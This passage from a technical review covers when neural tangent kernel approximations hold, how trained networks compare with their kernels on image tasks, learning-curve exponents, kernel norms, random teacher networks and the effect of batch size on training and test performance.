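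Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, looked more closely at the early steps. They trained a small convolutional network on 64,000 synthetic images of dogs and horses. For the first 140 steps, about half an epoch, the network and the kernel method built from its initial weights had similar test errors, and the kernel built from the network's current weights hardly improved. After that, the test errors of the network and the initial kernel diverged, and the current kernel's error fell roughly as a power of the number of steps. Vyas and colleagues therefore dispute that kernel learning happens mainly in the first few epochs. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of axes, because a slow constant change per epoch can look like steady progress on a logarithmic scale. In both studies the kernel was still improving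 long after the lazy description had failed.

### When the kernel approximation is valid

For a smooth two-layer network of width m, the bound of Boix-Adserà and Littwin limits the gap between the network and its linear approximation to order t/√m, where t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Ignoring the constant, the bound keeps a network with 2,048 neurons within 0.1 of its linear approximation only until t is about 4.5. Guaranteeing the same accuracy until t = 100 takes a million neurons. The bound doesn't cover the large steps that people use in practice.

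Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, numerically tested a condition of this kind from a theorem about natural gradient descent, a method that rescales each gradient using the kernel matrix. The condition requires the kernel matrix at the initial weights to be invertible and the network's gradients to stay nearly constant within a ball around those weights. The ball's radius is three times the norm of the initial error vector, divided by the square root of the kernel matrix's smallest eigenvalue.

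The invertibility condition was easy to satisfy, and about 500 neurons were enough on a toy problem with 16 data points. To test the condition on the gradients, Wenger and colleagues moved the weights in random directions to the edge of the ball and measured how much the gradients changed. A two-layer ReLU network failed at every width they tried, up to ten million neurons. The known bound on the change shrinks only as m^(−1/6), so reducing it tenfold takes a million times as many neurons. For a WideResNet, a widened residual network, on 400 CIFAR-10 images, the measured value was many orders of magnitude too large, and more data made this worse. We would expect this from the formula for the radius, since more examples lengthen the error vector and usually shrink the smallest eigenvalue.

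The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so networks that fail it may still stay in the lazy regime, but the theorem doesn't cover them. Daniely's network avoids this problem because its output weights are large.

Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, prove that when a ReLU network of any finite width is trained with the logistic loss, its neural tangent kernel eventually moves away from its infinite-width limit. The logistic loss is positive at every finite output, so training keeps pushing the outputs away from zero. If the kernel stayed near its limit, the outputs at all the training points would grow without bound. The weights would then have to grow too, and because the kernel of a ReLU network grows with its weights, the kernel could not stay near its limit.

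The departure that Yu and colleagues prove may be tiny. Their lower bound is λ₀/(2n²), where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix on n examples. Since λ₀ can't exceed the matrix's average diagonal entry, the bound for 1,000 examples is at most a two-millionth of that average. The change was clear in their experiments, but they trained for very long. They trained a four-layer network of width 500 for 100,000 epochs to tell odd from even handwritten digits in MNIST, and its kernel values at three selected points drifted. Daniely's theorem allows the logistic loss but doesn't conflict with this result, because it fixes the number of steps first and then chooses the output weights to suit that number.

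The kernel picture works in some simple cases. *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2020) reports that earlier experiments on MNIST showed good agreement between the infinite-width kernel and a fully connected network of width 10,000.

### Networks against their kernels on the same images

A network that leaves the lazy regime does not always beat its kernel. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) compared networks with their kernels on CIFAR-10, using 45,000 training images. The baseline networks used squared loss, small constant steps and no regularisation, to match the theory as closely as possible. The fully connected network had three layers of 2,048 neurons, and the convolutional ones had eight layers of 512 channels. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for the version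 with NTK scaling.

| Architecture | Baseline network | Infinite-width NTK | Average of 64 networks | Large steps, weight decay, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 55.4 |
| Convolutional, flattened output | 60.7 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 77.5 |
| Convolutional, pooled output | 80.6 | 77.0 | 85.2 | 82.4 |

The kernel is more accurate than the baseline network in the first two rows and less accurate in the third. The fully connected network does worse than the kernel because its random initial weights leave a random component in its predictions, whereas the kernel's prediction averages over all initialisations. Averaging the predictions of 64 networks closes the gap. Subtracting the network's initial output, which has the same effect as Daniely's pairing of neurons, raises the fully connected network's accuracy from 46.2% to 51.7%, but raises the pooled network's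 by only about one point.

Large steps and weight decay move the weights away from their starting values, so the trained network no longer matches the kernel. Together with early stopping, they raise the accuracy of the flattened convolutional network by 17 percentage points. Lee and colleagues also found that the conjugate kernel, which comes from training only the output layer, usually did at least as well as the tangent kernel. All of these accuracies are well below the roughly 95% that ordinary residual networks reach with standard training.

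In other comparisons, too, whether the kernel or the finite network is more accurate depends on the architecture and the amount of data. Arora and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, found the convolutional tangent kernel about 6% less accurate than the matching finite network on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. In *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2019), however, the kernel beat ResNet-34 by 1% to 3% with 10 to 640 training images.

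The later *Depth-induced NTK* (2025) separates the effect of training from that of width by extracting kernels from networks after 60 epochs and using them for regression. The trained kernel of a deep network only 20 neurons wide was about as accurate as a wide network's on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and clearly more accurate on CIFAR-10. So a network far too narrow for any of the lazy theorems can still end up with a good kernel.

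### How fast the error falls with more data

The gap between two learning curves can change with sample size, so Vyas and colleagues compared the curves' slopes. They fitted a power law, n^(−a), to the test error on the dog-and-horse task. All three models used the same optimiser and stopped at the best point.

| Model | Exponent a | Examples needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | about 10 times as many |
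| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | about 26 times as many |
| Kernel of the finite network at its initial weights | 0.185 | about 42 times as many |

The network kept its advantage over the kernel in every variation tested. A step size three times larger gave an exponent of 0.333, and one ten times smaller gave 0.262. Networks with 16 and 1,024 channels in the first layer, instead of 64, had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279. Full-batch gradient descent gave 0.294, so mini-batch noise accounts for little of the gap between the network and the kernel.

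The network and the kernel coincide at infinite width, so if the kernel predicts worse than a finite network, extra width must eventually hurt. Vyas and colleagues saw signs of this with 4,000 training images, where test error fell with width and then rose towards the kernel's. The rise was stronger on a house-number task with 1,000 images, which allowed widths of up to 4,096. Many of the lazy theorems improve as the network widens because they measure success by closeness to the kernel method, even when that closeness makes the network's predictions worse.

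The trained network is still close to a kernel method in one sense, because a kernel extracted after training on n images and then fitted to the same n images matched the network's test error. But this kernel depends on how much data the network was trained on. Vyas and colleagues extracted kernels after training on up to a million images and fitted each to only 500, and accuracy kept rising with the size of the original training set. No kernel fixed in advance, even a partly trained one, reproduced the network's exponent.

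In theory, learning curves can fall in steps instead of following a single power law. *Learning Curves of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Kernel Regression* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) derives the excess risk of one-pass SGD with a kernel on the sphere when the number of examples n is a power of the dimension d. For a target with finite kernel norm, the risk falls as 1/n until n reaches about d, stays flat until n is about d², falls again until d³, and so on. On average over these stages, it falls as n^(−1/2). In 100 dimensions, the flat stretch would run from about 100 to 10,000 examples, so an exponent fitted over a short range could be anything between 0 and 1. Images are not uniform on a sphere, and this result does not establish whether their learning curves have such steps.

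### What the kernel norm would have to be

These exponents are also evidence about M, the kernel norm that sets the number of examples in Daniely's theorem. If some function of finite norm matched the labels exactly, the kernel method's squared error would fall at least as fast as n^(−1/2). Its classification error would too, because with labels of ±1 it is never larger than the mean squared error. The measured exponent of 0.213 therefore suggests that no function of moderate norm fits the dog-and-horse labels and that M must grow as the required accuracy increases.

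Daniely's bound gives a rough idea of how quickly M would have to grow as the target error falls. The bound's step term is proportional to M/√n, so at a fixed M, halving the target error takes four times as many examples. Halving the kernel's measured error took about 26 times as many. For the bound to follow the measured curve, M would have to grow by a factor of √26/2, or about 2.5, each time the target error halved.

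Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, offer evidence that points the other way. The smallest norm of a function that fits n labels exactly satisfies

M² = Σᵢ (vᵢ·y)²/λᵢ,

where y is the vector of labels and vᵢ and λᵢ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the kernel matrix. Random labels have (vᵢ·y)² of about 1 in every direction, so small eigenvalues make M² large, at least of order n. On CIFAR-10, Marreddy and Liu found that (vᵢ·y)² was roughly proportional to λᵢ² for all but the leading eigenvectors, in both convolutional and fully connected networks. Each direction then adds to M² in proportion to λᵢ, and if the pattern continued for ever, M would stay bounded as the training set grew.

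Two images separated by a small angle θ show where the square comes from. Their kernel matrix has eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and the eigenvalue of the second is of order θ. If similar images have similar labels, y₁ − y₂ is also of order θ, so the labels' squared component along the second eigenvector is of order θ². The pair then adds only about θ²/θ = θ to M². With opposite labels, the pair would add about 1/θ, which grows without limit as the images get closer.

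Marreddy and Liu measured kernel matrices of only 100 images at a time, averaging over 500 batches. Few pairs among 100 random photographs are close, so these measurements don't capture the smallest eigenvalues of the full 50,000-image matrix, which matter most for M. This may explain the tension with the learning curves, which came from a different network and up to hundreds of thousands of images.

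The alignment helps explain why training is faster than some theorems predict. Classical NTK results bound the training loss by a factor that shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the step size, t is the number of steps and λ is the smallest eigenvalue. This treats the labels as if they lay entirely in the slowest direction. For a five-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, this bound stayed almost flat while the real loss fell quickly. A bound that uses the whole spectrum followed the real loss closely. Daniely's bound avoids this problem because it depends on M, not on the smallest eigenvalue.

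Few papers measure M directly. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* computed M/√n, up to a constant, on two-class subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that both this quantity and the test error rose as the share of random labels increased.

### How evenly real images are spread

The factor R²/d in Daniely's width equals λmax, the largest share of the inputs' squared length that lies along any one direction. Basic statistics of image sets are enough to estimate it.

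CIFAR-10 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, have means of about 0.49, 0.48 and 0.45 in the three colour channels and standard deviations of about 0.25, 0.24 and 0.26. The direction of a uniform greyish image therefore accounts for at least 78% of the squared length of a typical picture. Subtracting the mean reduces this concentration, but pictures still differ mainly in overall brightness, and the leading principal component of the centred images accounts for about 29% of the variance, compared with about 10% for centred MNIST digits.

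| Images | d | λmax | R | Largest possible R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread inputs | any | 1/d | 1 | √d |
| CIFAR-10, raw pixels | 3,072 | at least 0.78 | at least 49 | 55 |
| CIFAR-10, centred | 3,072 | 0.29 | 30 | 55 |
| MNIST, centred | 784 | 0.10 | 9 | 28 |

These values ignore the final rescaling of each image to length 1, which would shift them somewhat. The theorem reduces the required width by a factor of 1/λmax compared with the worst case, which is about 1.3 for raw CIFAR-10 images, 3.4 for centred ones and 10 for centred MNIST. The reviewer who expected most real inputs to lose the factor of d was therefore largely right about images. With a Lipschitz loss, the same ratio limits the gain from larger batches, which stops at about d/R² examples, or three or four for centred CIFAR-10.

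Whitening, which rescales the inputs so that all directions have similar variance, moves R towards 1. Lee and colleagues applied a softened version to CIFAR-10. This raised the tangent kernel's accuracy from 77.0% to 83.2% for the pooled convolutional architecture, but only from 58.3% to 59.7% for the fully connected one. The accuracy of the fully connected baseline network fell by about one percentage point. Whitening also changes which functions have a small kernel norm, so a lower R is not a benefit in itself.

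For example, suppose the labels of centred CIFAR-10 images depended on one direction that carries 1% of the images' squared length. The linear function along that direction with typical value 1 has kernel norm 2/√0.01 = 20 under the ReLU kernel. Reducing each of the theorem's two error terms to 0.05 would then take 160,000 steps and about 46,000 pairs of neurons.

The theorem's width requirement is pessimistic because it bounds the error using the brightness direction, while the neurons' displacements for this function point along the 1% direction. Applying the variance calculation to this function alone gives a width of 1,600 pairs. The bound on the number of steps cannot be reduced in this way. With fresh examples, it requires more than three times as many images as the CIFAR-10 training set contains to learn a single linear feature.

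Real training runs look different. The fully connected network of Lee and colleagues used batches of 100, so one pass through its 45,000 images is 450 steps. With M = 20, the step term after one pass is 0.94, which is too large to be useful. The dog-and-horse network took 32 epochs on 64,000 images, or roughly 12,000 steps, to bring its training error below 5%. The one-pass argument doesn't allow this reuse of data. The network's first layer had 64 channels, but convolutional channels are not directly comparable to fully connected neurons.

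### Random teacher networks

We can't tell from image data whether the guarantees are loose because images are easy or because SGD is better than the proofs show. Synthetic data with a known target help separate these explanations. In *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Near Optimal?*, Zhu, Jeon and Van Roy (2023) generated labels with a "teacher", a ReLU network with one hidden layer of k neurons and random Gaussian weights. They used Gaussian inputs in d dimensions and added noise of standard deviation σ = 0.1 or 0.2 to the labels. They varied both d and k over the powers of two from 1 to 128.

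For each combination, they trained a second ReLU network on the examples, doubling the number of examples until the average error over at least 32 random teachers fell below a target ε. The error was the mean squared distance from the teacher's noise-free output, divided by 2σ². They tuned the second network's width on held-out data and trained it with Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight, using batches of 64, a decaying step size and early stopping.

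The number of examples, n, grew almost in proportion to dk/ε, with fitted lines n ≈ 1.79·dk/ε for σ = 0.1 and n ≈ 1.11·dk/ε for σ = 0.2. With d = k = 64 and ε = 0.1, the first line gives about 73,000 examples, or 17 for each of the teacher's 4,224 parameters. The best known upper bound for an optimal learner with unlimited computation has the same form up to logarithmic factors. Training took between 1,600 and 2,000 gradient evaluations per example, including the search for a good width, and this number did not grow with n.

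At σ = 0.1, a network with k neurons, as many as the teacher, had on average 2.8 times the error of one with a tuned width, and a network with 4k neurons had 1.5 times. So moderate over-parameterisation helped, but widths far smaller than those in the lazy theorems were enough.

The experimental results can be consistent with known lower bounds because the bounds concern the hardest teacher network, while the experiments average over random ones. Zhu, Jeon and Van Roy recount that two 2020 papers, one led by Surbhi Goel and the other by Ilias Diakonikolas, proved that gradient descent on batches can't efficiently learn every teacher with one hidden layer. For some teachers, the number of examples or steps must grow faster than any polynomial in the dimension or the width.

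The Hermite expansion suggests why random teachers are easier to learn. The ReLU has non-zero terms of degree 1 and 2, and these almost never cancel in a sum of random neurons, so the gradient carries a signal from the first step. A hard teacher's weights are arranged so that the low-degree terms do cancel.

In the experiments, the number of examples grew noticeably faster than 1/ε for the smallest target errors, and somewhat faster than k in high dimension. Because n doubled at each stage, each sample size is accurate only to within a factor of two. The proven guarantees are still weaker than the measurements suggest is possible. Zhu, Jeon and Van Roy list guarantees for efficient algorithms on such teachers, but the number of examples required is either a high power of d and k or, with Gaussian weights, exponential. The nearly linear 2026 guarantee for multi-index models comes closer, but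 it covers only polynomial targets with a fixed number of hidden directions, whereas the teachers here had up to 128.

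## How does batch size affect test performance in real training?

A larger batch can change the number of steps that training needs, the number of examples it needs, and the test error of the finished network. These effects are easy to confuse because most experiments fix the number of epochs. A batch 32 times larger then takes 1/32 as many steps, and either change could cause a worse result. The best step size also tends to grow with the batch size, as in the smooth convex bound, so a fair comparison requires tuning the step size at every batch size.

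### Sharp and flat minima

The dispute over test error began with practitioners' reports that large batches produce worse networks. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, tested this on six networks that classify images or speech sounds. They trained each network with Adam from five random starts until the training loss stopped falling, once with batches of 256 and once with batches of a tenth of the training set (5,000 to 72,000 examples). Training accuracy was above 98% in every case, but all six networks had lower test accuracy when trained with the large batch.

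Keskar and colleagues attributed the difference to the shape of the training loss around the final weights. A minimum is flat if the loss changes little when the weights move slightly, and sharp if it rises steeply. To measure sharpness, they let every weight w move by up to 0.001·(|w| + 1) and searched for the largest rise in the loss, expressed as a percentage of one plus the loss at the final weights. The table gives test accuracy in per cent and this measure of sharpness.

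| Network | Data | Test, small batch | Test, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST digits | 98.0 | 97.8 | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected | TIMIT speech | 64.0 | 59.5 | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 89.2 | 87.3 | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional | CIFAR-100 | 49.6 | 46.5 | 30 | 259 |
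| Deep convolutional | CIFAR-100 | 63.1 | 57.8 | 13 | 422 |

They propose that gradient noise pushes the weights out of narrow basins until they reach one wide enough to hold them, and that large batches produce too little noise for this. To test this, they saved the weights after each of 100 epochs of small-batch training and started a large-batch run from each saved set. Runs that started from the first few epochs ended in sharp minima and tested poorly, while those that started later ended in flat minima and tested well. Small-batch training also ended 3 to 10 times as far from the initial weights as large-batch training did.

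The evidence that sharpness causes the worse test results is weaker. With the large batch, the MNIST network's minimum was 167 times sharper and its test accuracy was 0.2 percentage points lower, while the shallow CIFAR-100 network's minimum was 9 times sharper and its accuracy was 3.1 points lower. When Keskar and colleagues added randomly flipped, rotated and shifted images to the training data, the deep networks tested about as well with large batches as with small ones, but the large-batch minima stayed sharp.

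Sharpness also depends on how the weights represent the function. *Train longer, generalize better* (Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry, 2017) cites an objection by Laurent Dinh and colleagues that multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights by a positive constant and dividing its output weights by the same constant can make the curvature arbitrarily large without changing any prediction. For example, one neuron with input weight 1 and output weight 1 fits the label 1 at x = 1 exactly. Changing the weights to 10 and 0.1 raises the curvature of the squared loss along the output weight from 1 to 100. The measure used by Keskar and colleagues rises about ninefold, although the two networks compute the same function.

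### Too few updates

Hoffer and colleagues proposed a different cause, which is that large-batch runs take too few steps. On the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, an epoch has 391 steps with batches of 128 and only 12 with batches of 4,096. They trained six image classifiers by SGD with momentum at both batch sizes (256 and 4,096 for the Wide ResNet), then made three changes to the large-batch runs, each on top of the one before:

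- They multiplied the step size by the square root of the ratio of batch sizes, which is about 5.7 when the batch grows from 128 to 4,096.
- They changed batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's input by its mean and variance over the batch, to use groups of 128 examples within the large batch. They call this ghost batch normalisation.
- They trained for as many steps as the small-batch run.

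The table gives validation accuracy in per cent.

| Network and data | Small batch | Batch of 4,096 | Larger steps | Ghost normalisation | Equal number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.3 | 97.1 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 98.5 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 87.8 | 84.0 | 86.2 | 86.4 | 88.2 |
| ResNet44, CIFAR-10 | 92.8 | 86.1 | 89.3 | 90.5 | 93.1 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.3 | 84.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 | 93.0 |
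| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 61.3 | 51.5 | 57.4 | 57.5 | 63.2 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.7 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 71.2 | 73.6 |

The gap disappears when the numbers of steps are equal. However, the runs in the last column use up to 32 times as many epochs, and compute proportionally more gradients, without reducing the number of steps. These results show that a large batch need not harm final accuracy, but not that it speeds up training.

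Hoffer and colleagues observed that the weights' distance from their starting point grows like the logarithm of the number of steps at every batch size. They compared this to a particle moving on a rugged landscape, where the time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height. If the growth rate were the same for small and large batches, the large-batch weights would travel only about two thirds as far in 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, because they take fewer steps. Barriers may not be needed to explain the logarithm, though, because Soudry and colleagues later found the same growth in logistic regression on separable data, where the loss has no barriers.

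Priya Goyal and colleagues showed in 2017 that large batches can also speed up training, in experiments with a residual network on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs. They raised the step size in proportion to the batch size, after a short warm-up with smaller steps. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports that this method lost no accuracy with batches of up to 8,192 images. Hoffer and colleagues found that proportional scaling worked less well on CIFAR-10.

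### Tuning at every batch size

In a much larger study, *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (2018), Christopher Shallue and colleagues tuned the optimiser's settings separately for each batch size. They found no evidence that larger batches raise test error, and attributed most of the earlier disagreement to differences in tuning and computing budgets.

Two later studies complicate this conclusion. In 2020, Samuel Smith, Erich Elsen and Soham De compared batch sizes at a fixed number of epochs and at a fixed number of steps, with careful tuning. Networks trained with very large batches could do worse on test data even after the same number of steps and with a lower training loss, so too few steps can't be the whole explanation. In 2021, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained modern networks on CIFAR-10 using the full training set in every step. Full-batch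 training matched SGD once they added explicit regularisation, which suggests that gradient noise helps but that regularisation can replace it.

Large gaps still appear in papers that do not retune for each batch size. In *Tula*, Tyagi and Wang (2026) trained four convolutional networks by SGD with momentum, using one initial step size per network and cutting it after fixed numbers of epochs. AlexNet's accuracy on a set of 9,000 images fell from 82% with batches of 128 to 37% with batches of 2,048. Before the last cut in step size, training takes about 5,300 steps with batches of 128 but only about 330 with batches of 2,048, so the larger batch had far less training at the same step size.

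Tyagi and Wang also tried scaling the step size in proportion to the batch size, and they tried LARS, which sets each layer's step size from the ratio of its weight norm to its gradient norm. They don't report searching for the best step size at each batch size. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. For ResNet50, a prediction counts as correct if the right class is among the model's top five.

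| Network | Batch size | Same step size | Proportional step size | LARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 1,024 | 79.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 4,096 | 64.7 | 70.1 | 86.8 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | 83.3 | 7.5 | 52.9 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 70.2 | 5.0 | 48.6 |

With LARS, ResNet50's accuracy rises with the batch size. VGG11 barely learns under proportional scaling, which raises its step size from 0.01 to 0.08 at a batch of 1,024. A step size between the two might have worked. Tyagi and Wang's measurements therefore show how standard recipes behave as the batch grows, but not the best accuracy a large batch can reach.

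The theory agrees with the tuned experiments up to moderately large batches. For smooth convex losses, the worst-case gap between training loss and population risk depends on the sum of the step sizes and hardly on how batches are chosen, so a large-batch run with suitable steps should test about as well as a small-batch one. This theory doesn't explain the loss in accuracy that Smith and colleagues measured at very large batches. The constructions in which full-batch descent fails aren't a good guide to real networks either, because penalising the weights doesn't help in those problems, whereas regularisation closed the gap between full-batch and mini-batch training in the experiments of Geiping and colleagues.

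### The gradient noise scale and the critical batch size

How many steps a larger batch saves is easier to predict than how it affects test error. Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI based their prediction on a quantity that can be measured during training, in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018). The gradient noise scale is

b_noise = σ²/‖∇F‖²,

where σ² is the variance of the gradient on one example, summed over all weights, and ∇F is the gradient of the loss F averaged over all the data. At a batch size of b_noise, the noise in the batch gradient is as large as the gradient itself.

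A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose the loss has the same curvature β in every direction. A step of size η on a batch of size b then reduces the loss on average by

η‖∇F‖² − (βη²/2)(‖∇F‖² + σ²/b).

The best step size is 1/β divided by 1 + b_noise/b, and the reduction in loss shrinks by the same factor. Well below the noise scale, doubling the batch size nearly doubles the best step size and the progress per step. Well above it, a larger batch changes almost nothing. For training to a fixed target loss, this gives

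T = T_min(1 + b*/b)  and  n = n_min(1 + b/b*).

Here T_min is the smallest number of steps that any batch size allows, n_min is the smallest number of examples, and b* = n_min/T_min is the critical batch size. If the noise scale stayed constant during training, it would equal b*. At the critical batch size, training takes 2T_min steps and 2n_min examples.

McCandlish and colleagues estimate the noise scale with little extra computation when several processors share a batch. The expected squared length of a batch gradient is ‖∇F‖² + σ²/b, so measuring it before and after averaging across processors gives two equations for ‖∇F‖² and σ². For example, if each of ten processors handles 100 examples, the squared length might be 21 on a single processor and 3 after averaging. The difference of 18 equals σ²(1/100 − 1/1,000), so σ² = 2,000, ‖∇F‖² = 1 and the noise scale is 2,000. If reaching the target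 loss takes at least 5,000 steps, the formulas give the following numbers.

| Batch size | Steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 55,000 | 11 million |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 20 million |
| 20,000 | 5,500 | 110 million |

Whether a larger batch saves time also depends on the hardware. Keskar and colleagues give an example in which small batches use 20% of a cluster's capacity and batches ten times larger use all of it. Each step then takes twice as long with the larger batch, so training finishes sooner only if it takes fewer than half as many steps. In the table, going from a batch size of 200 to 2,000 easily meets this condition, but going from 2,000 to 20,000 does not, because it takes 55% as many steps.

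The predicted curve of training steps against batch size agrees in shape with measurements. Kamo and Iiduka (2025), in *Increasing Batch Size Improves Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum*, summarise the experiments of Shallue and others as showing that each doubling of the batch size halves the number of steps, which holds only below the critical batch size. The convex theory gives the same curve, since the noise scale at excess risk ε is at least half of the smooth-loss threshold σ²/(βε). The theory is much less useful for predicting where the curve flattens. For a Lipschitz loss and centred CIFAR-10 images, the bound derived from Daniely's condition on the inputs stopped improving at three or four examples per batch, while Goyal and colleagues benefited from batches of thousands on ImageNet.

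The critical batch size also depends on the step size and the stage of training. McCandlish and colleagues report that the noise scale changes with the step size, so they recommend measuring it in a run with a well-tuned step size. The noise scale also tends to grow during training, because the gradient shrinks faster than the noise. Practitioners still use it to choose batch sizes. For instance, *Masterful* (2022) describes a commercial training platform for computer vision that starts its batch size search by computing the noise scale.

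### Language-model pretraining at a constant step size

Developers of large language models also rely on fitted power laws. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes one from DeepSeek in which the best batch size grows as the total computation to the power 0.327. By this rule, a run with ten times the computation should use a batch about twice as large.

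Zhou and colleagues argue that the critical-batch formula fails for a schedule that many recent models use, in which the step size rises briefly, stays constant for most of training and then decays. They trained language models of 122 million to 1 billion parameters with batches of 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens. By the formula, a larger batch should always need more tokens to reach a given loss. This was true in their runs at high losses, but at lower losses the larger batches needed fewer tokens. They conclude that every target loss has a minimum batch size, and that training with smaller batches never reaches that loss.

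However, they used the same step size, 0.0006, for every batch size, whereas the formula assumes the best step size for each. Kamo and Iiduka's theorem shows what to expect in that case, although it covers SGD with momentum and Zhou and colleagues used AdamW, a version of Adam. For a smooth loss, the smallest expected squared gradient length over T steps is at most

2(F₀ − F*)/(ηT) + c·βησ²/b,

where F₀ − F* is the initial excess training loss and c is about 1.9 for a momentum of 0.9. The second term does not shrink with more steps, so at a constant step size a small batch leaves a noise floor. Halving the step size lowers this floor as much as doubling the batch does. The minimum batch sizes that Zhou and colleagues found therefore describe one step size, and a smaller step size or the final decay phase might let small batches catch up.

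Increasing the batch size during training also removes the floor. Kamo and Iiduka prove that the bound on the gradient length falls as 1/√T if the batch grows fast enough, for example by doubling at regular intervals with a momentum of 0.9. In the large-scale test by Zhou and colleagues, raising the batch from 2 million to 6 million tokens gave a lower training loss than keeping it at 4 million. If each of the four batch sizes ran for one 125-billion-token interval, the schedule took about 12% more steps than the constant batch, which may explain part of the gain.

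### Batches of a single sequence

For a fixed amount of fresh data, the convex bounds are at least as good for small batches as for large ones, and Daniely's bound is best at a batch size of 1. Language models are a natural test of whether small batches also do well in practice, because developers usually train them for about one pass over the data. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 30 million parameters on 600 million tokens of web text. Their batches ranged from 1 to 4,096 sequences of 512 tokens, so training took 1.2 million steps with the smallest batch and fewer than 300 with the largest. They searched over step sizes and decay rates at every batch size, for plain SGD and for three other, more elaborate optimisers.

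All four optimisers reached their lowest validation loss at the smallest batch size and performed almost equally well there. With larger batches, the loss rose and the differences between optimisers widened. The loss was also less sensitive to optimiser settings at small batch sizes. With Adam and a single sequence per batch, it was nearly optimal over the whole range of step sizes and decay rates tested.

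Several earlier studies found that small batches hurt language models. Marek and colleagues trace one of these results to the use of the same Adam decay rate at every batch size. Adam divides each weight's update by a running average of its past gradient sizes, and the decay rate determines how many steps the average covers. With a fixed decay rate, a small batch makes the average cover too few examples, so it is noisy. Marek and colleagues instead adjust the decay rate to keep the average's half-life constant in tokens. A decay rate of 0.95 at 512 sequences per batch becomes 0.95^(1/512), or about 0.9999, at one sequence per batch. In both cases, a gradient's contribution to the average halves after about 7,000 sequences. After this change, batches of 16 and 32 did as well as batches of 128 and 256 in the earlier study's setting.

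The results for larger models are less complete. With tuned step sizes on a model with 124 million parameters, Adam with one sequence per batch matched AdamW with 512 sequences per batch, and SGD was slightly worse. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, SGD with one sequence per batch matched AdamW with 512, but Marek and colleagues tried four step sizes for SGD and used default settings for AdamW.

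These experiments support the prediction about examples and make the theorems' algorithm more relevant, since Daniely analyses SGD with small fresh batches. However, the gradient from a batch of one sequence averages 512 predictions, so it is not a batch of one example in his sense. Small batches also slow training, since a processor works efficiently only on at least several hundred tokens at once. Marek and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest batch that keeps the hardware fully used, which can still mean millions of tokens on a large cluster.

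### Batch size and the choice of optimiser

How much SGD benefits from small batches depends on the data and the architecture. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, compared Adam and SGD with momentum on text, images, molecules and the human genome. They fixed the number of examples, tuned the step size and momentum at each batch size, and measured the final training loss. As the batch grew, the advantage shifted from SGD to Adam. In a text model with 50 million parameters and batches of 1,024 sequences, SGD's final loss was about 8% higher than Adam's. On images the shift came at much larger batches, and a ResNet50 still did better with SGD at a batch size of 65,536. Validation results for one image model and one text model followed the same pattern.

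On the genome, Adam did better than SGD at every batch size, including 1. The model had 10 million parameters and read the sequence one letter at a time. Zhang and colleagues used the same value for both of Adam's decay rates, but this can't explain Adam's lead because it makes Adam worse with small batches. The range of step sizes they tried for SGD is a more likely weakness. At a batch size of 1, the smallest step size was 0.01, the same as at 1,024, and the best value may be lower.

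They also compare theoretical convergence bounds for two simplified optimisers. One takes steps of fixed length along the averaged gradient, and the other, a stand-in for Adam, uses only the sign of each entry. Depending on the curvature and the noise, either the same method has the better bound at every batch size, which can be the first or the second, or the first is better for small batches and the second for large ones. All three patterns occurred in the experiments. The comparison is loose, however, because one bound controls the length of the gradient and the other the sum of its absolute entries, which can be larger by a factor of up to the square root of the number of weights.

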